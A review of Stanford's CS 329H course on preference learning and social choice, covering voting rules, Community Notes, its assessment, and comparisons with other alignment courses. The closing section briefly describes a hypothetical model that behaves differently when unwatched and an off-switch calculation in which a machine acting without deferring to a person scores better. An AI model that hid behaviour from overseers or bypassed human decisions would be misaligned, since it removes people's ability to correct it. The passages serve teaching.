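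- **Majority labels.** Many developers record only the majority's answer to each comparison. This changes the voting rule to Copeland's, which counts how many majority contests an option wins. A wins two, B one and C none, so A comes first.
- **Near-duplicates.** If the language model writes four versions of A instead of one, each version scores 0.54 and B scores 0.52, so A wins. A proposed remedy gives less weight to responses that closely resemble others, but someone must first decide what counts as a close resemblance.
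- **Shared parameters.** A real reward model can't set each response's score independently. Luise Ge and colleagues proved that a reward model that is linear in fixed features can rank two responses in the wrong order even when every annotator agrees about them.

### Alternatives to a single ranking

In *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025) use the same preferences, with colours as the options, to argue for replacing standard RLHF with maximal lotteries. The model would draw its response at random from a distribution that no other distribution can beat on average in majority votes. If a Condorcet winner exists, the lottery always picks it, so the model would always give response A. If preferences form the circle described above, each response comes up a third of the time. Maura-Rivero and colleagues proved that these lotteries are approximated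 by Nash learning from human feedback, an existing method that trains a model to produce responses people prefer to those of any rival model. In their experiments, Nash learning followed the majority more reliably than standard RLHF.

However, following the majority gives 40% of people their last choice, A, while nobody ranks B last. Suppose that everyone values their favourite at 1 and their last choice at 0. B then gives more total satisfaction than A if the majority values B at more than a third. The rankings don't measure how much the majority values B.

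Researchers use distortion to measure how much satisfaction can be lost because of this missing information. Distortion is the highest average satisfaction any policy could achieve divided by what the chosen policy achieves, in the worst case consistent with the comparisons. Halpern and colleagues report results by Gölz and colleagues for annotators who follow a Bradley-Terry model, where η sets how sharply choices respond to differences in utility. For large η, distortion is at least about η when a policy always picks the Borda winner, and about η/2 for Nash learning. No method that uses one comparison per annotator can guarantee distortion below η/2. Sharper choices make the problem worse because someone with a slight preference then answers like someone with a strong one.

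This is a good argument for using Nash learning to guard against the worst case, but it doesn't show that Nash learning satisfies people more on typical data. Asking each person for more than one comparison may help more. If each person makes only one, a developer can't tell whether the population is indifferent between two responses or strongly and evenly split. Under some conditions, two comparisons per person are enough to identify the different types of voter.

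*Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) instead proposes aligning models with people's preferences in proportion to how many people hold them. In the example, this would presumably mean giving response A about 60% of the time and B about 40%. The minority would then get its favourite in about 40% of conversations, whereas under a maximal lottery it would never get it.

### Community Notes and the liberal paradox

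The textbook's main case study deals with disagreement by estimating it and removing it. Community Notes is a feature of the social network X in which volunteers write notes that add context to posts and rate one another's notes. The model behind it is:

rating = overall mean + rater leniency + note quality + viewpoint match + noise

The viewpoint match is the rater's political position multiplied by the note's slant. The system estimates both from the ratings and accepts a note if its quality term exceeds a threshold.

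Suppose that 80% of raters have position +1 and 20% have position −1, and set the mean and leniency to zero. A partisan note with no quality and a slant of 0.8 gets 0.8 from the majority and −0.8 from the minority, for an average of 0.48. A neutral note with a quality of 0.4 gets 0.4 from everyone. A simple average ranks the partisan note higher, but the model attributes that note's support to the raters' viewpoint. With a quality threshold of 0.3, only the neutral note passes.

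Stanford compares this to finding a Condorcet winner across different subgroups. The comparison is loose because 80% of these raters prefer the partisan note, so it would win a head-to-head vote. Community Notes deliberately departs from majority rule, and its results depend on which viewpoints the volunteers hold. Stanford's next chapter, *Whose?*, points out that the volunteers are not representative, so the model may leave out some viewpoints.

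Some disagreements concern what other people should be allowed to have. Amartya Sen's liberal paradox of 1970 involves a prude, a lewd person and a controversial book. The prude would most like nobody to read it, but would rather read it than let the lewd person read it. The lewd person would most like the prude to read it, but would rather read it than leave it unread. If each person decides whether to read the book themselves, the prude's choice ranks nobody reading it above the prude reading it, and the lewd person's choice ranks the lewd person reading it above nobody reading it. But both prefer the prude reading it to the lewd person reading it. These three rankings form a circle, so no outcome respects both personal freedom and unanimous agreement. The course applies the paradox to content moderation, where users often have preferences about what others see.

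### The inversion problem

Voting theory accepts each person's stated ranking as accurate. The inversion problem is that a person's choices may not reflect what they want. In one of the textbook's examples, a smart pantry infers that someone prefers Doritos because that person takes them whenever they are available. The person may want to eat better but give in when the bag is within reach, and restocking the Doritos then makes the habit harder to break. Similarly, doctors prescribe differently late in the day as they tire, so a system that learned equally from all their decisions would treat the effects of fatigue as medical judgement.

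These cases need different remedies. An exercise in the textbook has an annotator who, after the first hour, answers at random 30% of the time. A true preference of 80% then shows up as 71%, and the estimated utility gap shrinks by about a third. The order survives, so giving less weight to late answers, or modelling fatigue directly, can repair most of the damage. The pantry's error may reverse the order, and watching more snacking only makes the system more confident in the wrong answer. It needs another kind of evidence, such as asking the person in advance what to stock. (The textbook's glossary uses "inversion problem" for something else, namely fair choices at one stage that lead to unfair results later.)

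The two inversion sessions in the autumn 2026 course were on "style control, surrogates" and "bounded rationality; computationally tractable choice". The schedule lists only these titles, but the terms have fairly standard meanings. Style control adds features such as length and formatting to the Bradley-Terry model, so that their effect is not counted in a response's score. If one response beats another 65% of the time, the gap in utility is 0.62. If the model attributes 0.50 of that to extra length, the remaining 0.12 corresponds to a 53% chance of winning. Community Notes makes the same kind of adjustment, and it requires the same judgement about what to remove. Some people want longer answers because they contain more, so style control can remove part of what those people value.

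A surrogate is a convenient measure that stands in for the outcome that matters, as clicks do for satisfaction. Optimizing a surrogate carries the same risk as reward hacking. Bounded rationality covers choices people make with limited time, attention and skill. For example, someone choosing between two long reports may read only the summaries. Work on computationally tractable choice is about which decisions a person could work out at all, since some ideals of rational choice require more calculation than anyone could do. These ideas replace the assumption that people's errors are random noise with an account of how people go wrong, which a system needs to infer preferences from behaviour. This inference is difficult because different combinations of goals and errors can explain the same behaviour.

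### Whose preferences count

Stanford's chapter on this question argues that every technical choice in preference learning also determines whose preferences count. The choice of annotators is the most obvious case. In *Whose Preferences?*, Lerner, Dorner and colleagues asked people recruited online how a content moderation system should treat pairs of comments that mention different social groups. The answers differed significantly with the annotators' race, age, politics, education and LGBTQ+ identity. In the running example, raising the larger group's share of the panel from 60% to 70% would change the winner, giving A a Borda score of 0.70 and B 0.65.

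The textbook illustrates the choice of queries with an imaginary AI assistant for peer review at a conference with 10,000 papers and 5,000 reviewers. A professor with a light teaching load writes 800 words per review, while a postdoc who works 60 hours a week writes 400 words at midnight. A designer who takes length as a sign of thoroughness will collect more data from the professor, and the assistant will suit the professor better than the postdoc. The textbook recommends sampling a minimum number of reviewers from each career stage and background, which somewhat reduces statistical efficiency.

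It also proposes adding workload to the preference model by subtracting a penalty for each paper already reviewed. As written, the penalty is the same for any two papers being compared, so it cancels out and can only affect whether a reviewer accepts another paper at all. To capture how tiredness changes a reviewer's choices between papers, workload would have to affect some kinds of paper more than others.

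The textbook warns that small biases can compound, because people who get poor help stop using the assistant and so provide less data. In its mathematical model, each round raises the ratio between two groups' quality of service to the power 1.2, so a 10% advantage becomes more than fourfold after 15 rounds. Stanford's *Whose Preferences?*, the accompanying slides, gives 40% after the same number of rounds. Neither number comes from a real system, and with an exponent of 0.8 instead of 1.2, the advantage almost disappears. Extra data usually brings diminishing returns, so designers should measure whether a gap is growing rather than assume that it will.

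A designer who wants to be fair still has to choose between definitions of fairness. Treating similar papers alike may leave a small subfield's papers with reviewers who have less expertise, because the subfield has few experts. Giving each subfield equally expert reviewers may require matching some papers less closely by topic. Stanford describes this conflict as a mathematical impossibility, but it arises only when the groups' circumstances differ, and would disappear if both subfields had enough experts.

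The reference model has a less visible influence. If developers train it on past reviews, people who wrote more influence it more. For example, if senior researchers make up 30% of reviewers and each writes three times as many reviews as a junior colleague, they supply 56% of the training text. The course suggests building a reference model for each reviewer and averaging them equally, though this gives noisier results because some reviewers have written very little.

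When the reference model also generates the responses that people compare, it affects the outcome of the vote. In the running example, C is nobody's favourite, but B has a higher Borda score than A only if the reference model produces C more than 20% of the time. The slides recommend writing such choices down in a template that records which value a decision favours, who benefits and who is harmed. For a reference model weighted by volume, the template lists statistical efficiency as the value, high-volume annotators as those who benefit and low-volume annotators as those harmed.

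## How the course trains researchers, and how it compares with other teaching

CS 329H began as a class in which students practised being researchers. In the first lecture in 2023, Koyejo announced "No homework, no exams". A research project counted for half the grade, presentations and lecture notes for 40%, and reviews of other students' work for 10%. Each student presented papers in one class, then helped write notes on that class and on one guest lecture. The textbook grew out of these notes, which were criticised and revised much as a conference paper is.

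In the second lecture, Koyejo had students practise designing a study. They modelled the choice "Should you take CS 329H or not?" and then designed a way to judge the quality of a language model. They had to decide what to measure, whom to ask, and whether to rely on revealed preferences (choices people make in real life) or stated preferences (choices they make in an experiment). Revealed preferences are often more accurate, but they may not cover the options a researcher cares about. For example, you can't tell from the enrolment records of a course without homework who would have taken it with homework.

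The course added homework in 2024, with four assignments of two to three weeks each, alongside a project and two student-led discussions. The assignments gave every student practice on the same material, whereas each student in 2023 had written up only two of the nineteen sessions. In 2024, students showed their projects at an expo on 4 December and had ten more days to finish them.

### Assessment in 2026

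The project still counts for half the grade in 2026, but the other half now comes from tests that students take without help. Three 15-minute closed-book quizzes make up 30%, and two 12-minute oral exams make up 20%. Students also complete eight weekly 15-minute interviews with an AI system. The interviews earn no marks, but students who miss three lose half a grade, and those who miss five lose a full grade.

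Stanford lets students use any AI tool on the project if they explain how and why they used it. A good project therefore no longer proves that the student understands the material, so the quizzes and oral exams matter more.

The project starts with a pre-analysis plan, in which students describe their question, methods and analysis before running any experiments. Medical researchers and economists use such plans to avoid choosing an analysis after seeing which gives the best result. Preference data make this especially tempting because a researcher can split annotators by background, split prompts by topic, or add a correction for length. If there is no real effect and each of 20 independent analyses has a 5% chance of a false positive, the chance of finding at least one is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

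The stated purpose of the plan in CS 329H is to give students feedback before the demanding work begins. The marking scheme includes no penalty for departing from it, so the plan protects less against selective reporting than a registered plan would. The plan is due on 4 November, before the sessions on inversion and aggregation, although Stanford suggests both as project topics.

The plan is worth 30% of the project mark, the final manuscript 60% and the code 10%. Someone else must be able to run the code and reproduce every figure and table. Students write in the style of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Formatting accounts for 20% of the project mark across the plan and manuscript, as much as the results and discussion and more than three times as much as the literature review. That seems a lot for something a template mostly does for them, though it may save students trouble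 when they first submit a paper.

### The guest lecturers

The 2023 guests came from most of the fields the course tries to connect. Jonathan Levav and Christian Wheeler spoke about marketing, Noah Goodman about psychology, and Dorsa Sadigh about robots that learn from human feedback. Diyi Yang covered ethics, with readings on whether crowdsourcing exploits workers. Nathan Lambert, then at the AI company Hugging Face, gave the only guest lecture on training language models.

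Vasilis Syrgkanis and Jason Hartline each lectured on how to get people to answer truthfully, a problem that engineers often overlook. The 2023 readings included Dražen Prelec's "Bayesian truth serum", a scoring rule for questions with no answer key. People give their own answer and predict how others will answer, and an answer scores well if it is more common than people predicted. For example, if 40% of annotators prefer a gentle reply but the typical prediction was 25%, that answer scores log(0.40/0.25), or 0.47. If the other 60% prefer a blunt reply and the typical prediction was 75%, that answer scores −0.22. People tend to think their own view is more common than others think it is, so they should expect their honest answer to score best.

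The 2024 guests included Tan Zhi Xuan from MIT, Rishi Bommasani from Stanford, and Colin Megill from Polis, a platform where people vote on one another's statements to help organizers find points of agreement. The 2026 guests include Cassidy Laidlaw, who has worked on hidden context, and Erdem Bıyık, whose paper with Sadigh on choosing questions in batches was a 2023 reading. They also include the economist Modibo Camara, who wrote the paper "Computationally Tractable Choice". The same phrase appears in the title of a 2026 session.

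### What became of the students and their projects

There is little public evidence of how well the course has prepared students for research. The course websites give no enrolment figures, and no published paper is known to have begun as a CS 329H project. Some may well have, but papers rarely credit the class where an idea started.

The clearest product of the students' work is the textbook. Stanford thanks 25 people in it, but not all are former students, since they include Mykel Kochenderfer, a Stanford professor. Another, Jared Moore, is most likely the Jared Moore who now teaches related subjects at Stanford. Stanford (2024) lists Moore as a guest lecturer on "Multivalue Alignment and AI Ethics" in the introductory AI safety course, three weeks after Truong spoke there on efficient alignment and evaluation. Moore also co-taught Stanford's *How to make a moral agent* (2026), on whether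 AI systems can be responsible for their decisions. Moore might have gone on to teach these subjects without CS 329H, so this is weak evidence about the course's effect.

Some other courses make more of their students' work public. Stanford's course on natural language processing, CS 224N, posts student reports online. One of these, Koh's *Comparative Analysis of Preference-Informed Alignment Techniques for Language Model Alignment*, tested several training methods on an open model, Mistral-7B, and found that DPO did best across tasks. A similar archive for CS 329H would show what its students can do, and the 2026 rules on reproducible code would make their results easy to check.

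The public can watch recordings of the 2024 lectures, but the 2026 recordings are available only through Stanford's internal course site. The book is still free to read. Stanford gives other teachers slides for chapters 1 to 6 but problem sets only for the first four, so they have less ready-made homework on disagreement and fairness. No outside course is known to have adopted the book, but researchers have started to use it, as the citation by Halpern and colleagues shows.

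### Alignment teaching at Stanford

CS 329X, on human-centred language models, ran alongside CS 329H in autumn 2026. It gives one session to learning from human preferences and spends much of the term on how people use language models, with sessions on AI companions, overreliance and sycophancy (a model's tendency to tell people what they want to hear) (Stanford, 2026). In *Learning from Human Preferences*, Yang describes an assignment in which students label their own preferences and then personalize a model to match them. This teaches them how it feels to choose between two responses when neither is clearly better, which is hard to learn from a formula. Stanford has also invited CS 329X students to co-author a report on the class's work, which gives them a direct route to publication.

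The introductory AI safety course, CS 120, is broader than CS 329H. Its autumn 2025 schedule (Stanford, 2025) has two sessions on human preferences and a guest lecture on social choice. The course also covers interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model), red teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses) and scalable oversight (supervising AI systems whose work is hard for people to judge). Its website still showed the 2025 schedule in late November 2026, so the course may not have run that year.

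The undated Stanford course *MS&E338 Aligning Superintelligence* deals with AI that is much smarter than people and might not act as its operator intends. It explicitly leaves out how to combine conflicting human preferences, which is the subject of CS 329H's last unit. Koyejo also taught an AI governance course with three other instructors in winter 2025. According to Stanford, one week of it covered jailbreaks, adversarial attacks and red teaming.

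The student group Stanford AI Alignment aims to "accelerate students into highly-impactful careers in AI safety". The Stanford Center for AI Safety's *Executive Overview* describes its faculty's courses as a pipeline for safety researchers and practitioners. CS 329H's aims for 2026 are less specific, and a graduate could use the same skills to make a chatbot safer or a shopping site more persuasive.

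### Courses elsewhere and Lambert's book

The closest university courses are Scott Niekum's CS 690S at the University of Massachusetts Amherst (2026), Daniel Brown's CS 6960 Human-AI Alignment at the University of Utah (the dates on its schedule fit 2023), and Natasha Jaques's CSE 599J1 at the University of Washington. Boaz Barak's CS 2881r at Harvard is a general course on AI safety.

| Course | Main subject | Student work |
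|---|---|---|
| CS 329H, 2026 | Choice models, elicitation and aggregation | Project 50%, quizzes 30%, oral exams 20% |
| UMass, 2026 | Learning goals from people, then the safety of trained models | Project 40%; critiques, homework and quizzes 20% each |
| Washington, 2025 | Reinforcement learning from and among people | Project 50%, peer review 15%, participation 15%, reflections 10%, leading a discussion 10% |
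| Utah, 2023 | Machines that learn from and assist people | Homework, role-play analyses of papers, research project |
| Harvard, 2025 | AI safety and alignment | Includes a replication and experiments presented in class |

CS 329H starts from a choice between options, while UMass and Utah start from actions over time. Their students first learn behavioural cloning, in which a machine copies what a person does in each situation. Small errors can build up. A machine that copies a driver and makes a mistake in 1% of steps has only a 37% chance of getting through 100 steps without one, and a mistake may lead to a situation that the driver never demonstrated. Students then learn inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a person's goal from a sequence of actions. These methods matter more in robotics than in ranking two paragraphs. But none of the UMass, Utah or Washington schedules has a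 session named for voting theory or mechanism design.

Washington's course is the most like CS 329H in 2023. Students present papers, submit projects through conference software, bid on which ones to review, and write three reviews each. Another 55 students petitioned for a place.

Niekum's course has moved in the opposite direction to CS 329H. In 2024 it was called Human-Centric Machine Learning, and UMass' *CS 690* (2024) listed preference elicitation, active learning and bounded rationality among its topics. By 2026 it was called AI Alignment and had new sessions on interpretability, red teaming, adversarial robustness and deception. The schedule no longer included sessions on active reward learning and better models of human behaviour. Over the same period, Stanford added sessions on bounded rationality and on elicitation for language models.

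Both universities have changed their exams because of AI. In 2024 Niekum banned AI tools on assignments. In 2026 students can use them for everything except in-class quizzes, which are worth 20% of the grade. In CS 329H, quizzes and oral exams are worth 50%, so relying on AI puts more of a student's grade at risk.

Harvard's students start experimenting much earlier. According to *CS 2881r AI Safety Week 1 Introduction*, they replicated a paper on emergent misalignment before the first lecture. Emergent misalignment occurs when training a model on a narrow set of bad examples makes it misbehave more widely. A group of students then presented a small experiment at every lecture. In *Learnings from AI safety course so far*, Barak listed these experiments among the parts of the course that were working well. CS 329H students have about a month between submitting their plan and handing in their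 results, so they can experiment more carefully but make fewer attempts.

Lambert's online book, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, is for people who want to train a language model. It mainly covers RLHF and DPO, which get one session each in CS 329H, but also the earlier step of teaching a model to follow instructions. In Interconnects' *RLHF learning resources in 2024* (2024), Lambert noted that few resources covered the subject in depth apart from research papers, which were often confusing. An engineer who needs to train a model soon should probably start with Lambert's book. Truong, Haupt and Koyejo's book is more useful for deciding which comparisons to collect or what to do when annotators disagree.

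### What the course leaves out

None of the eighteen session titles for 2026 mentions interpretability, deception or tests for dangerous capabilities. Lecturers may still cover these topics, but they are clearly not central to the course.

The session on assistance games comes closest to them. In an assistance game, a person and a machine share a goal that only the person knows. A well-known example from MS&E338's readings is the off-switch game, a safety problem that depends directly on how reliable human choices are. Suppose a machine is considering an action that has a 60% chance of being worth +1 to the person and a 40% chance of being worth −1. Acting at once is worth 0.2 on average, and switching itself off is worth 0. If the machine lets the person decide, and the person is always right, the average is 0.6. If the person makes the wrong decision with probability e, the average falls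 to 0.6 − e, so the machine does better by acting at once when e is above 0.4.

A student could still finish the course without learning how to check what a trained model is doing. Suppose two models give identical answers throughout training, but one behaves differently when it detects that nobody is watching. People could not tell the models apart by comparing these answers, however many they compared. Interpretability and tests for deception are attempts to find the missing evidence. MIT AI Alignment's *AI Safety Fundamentals* (2026), the curriculum of a student reading group, covers RLHF in a unit on outer alignment, which is about giving a system the right goal. The next unit covers inner alignment, which is about whether the system adopts that goal.

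The best argument for the narrower focus is that students can learn these other topics elsewhere, while few courses teach choice models, experimental design and voting theory together. Niekum's course shows what a course can lose by adding more safety topics. The narrower focus is reasonable for Stanford students who also take a course like CS 120, but someone whose only introduction to alignment is the book will miss a large part of the field.

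The lack of a session on scalable oversight is harder to justify. Every method in the course relies on people being able to tell which of two results is better, which they may not be able to do for a long proof or a large program. The textbook lists this problem among the open challenges in its final chapter, and UMass and CS 120 have each given it a session.
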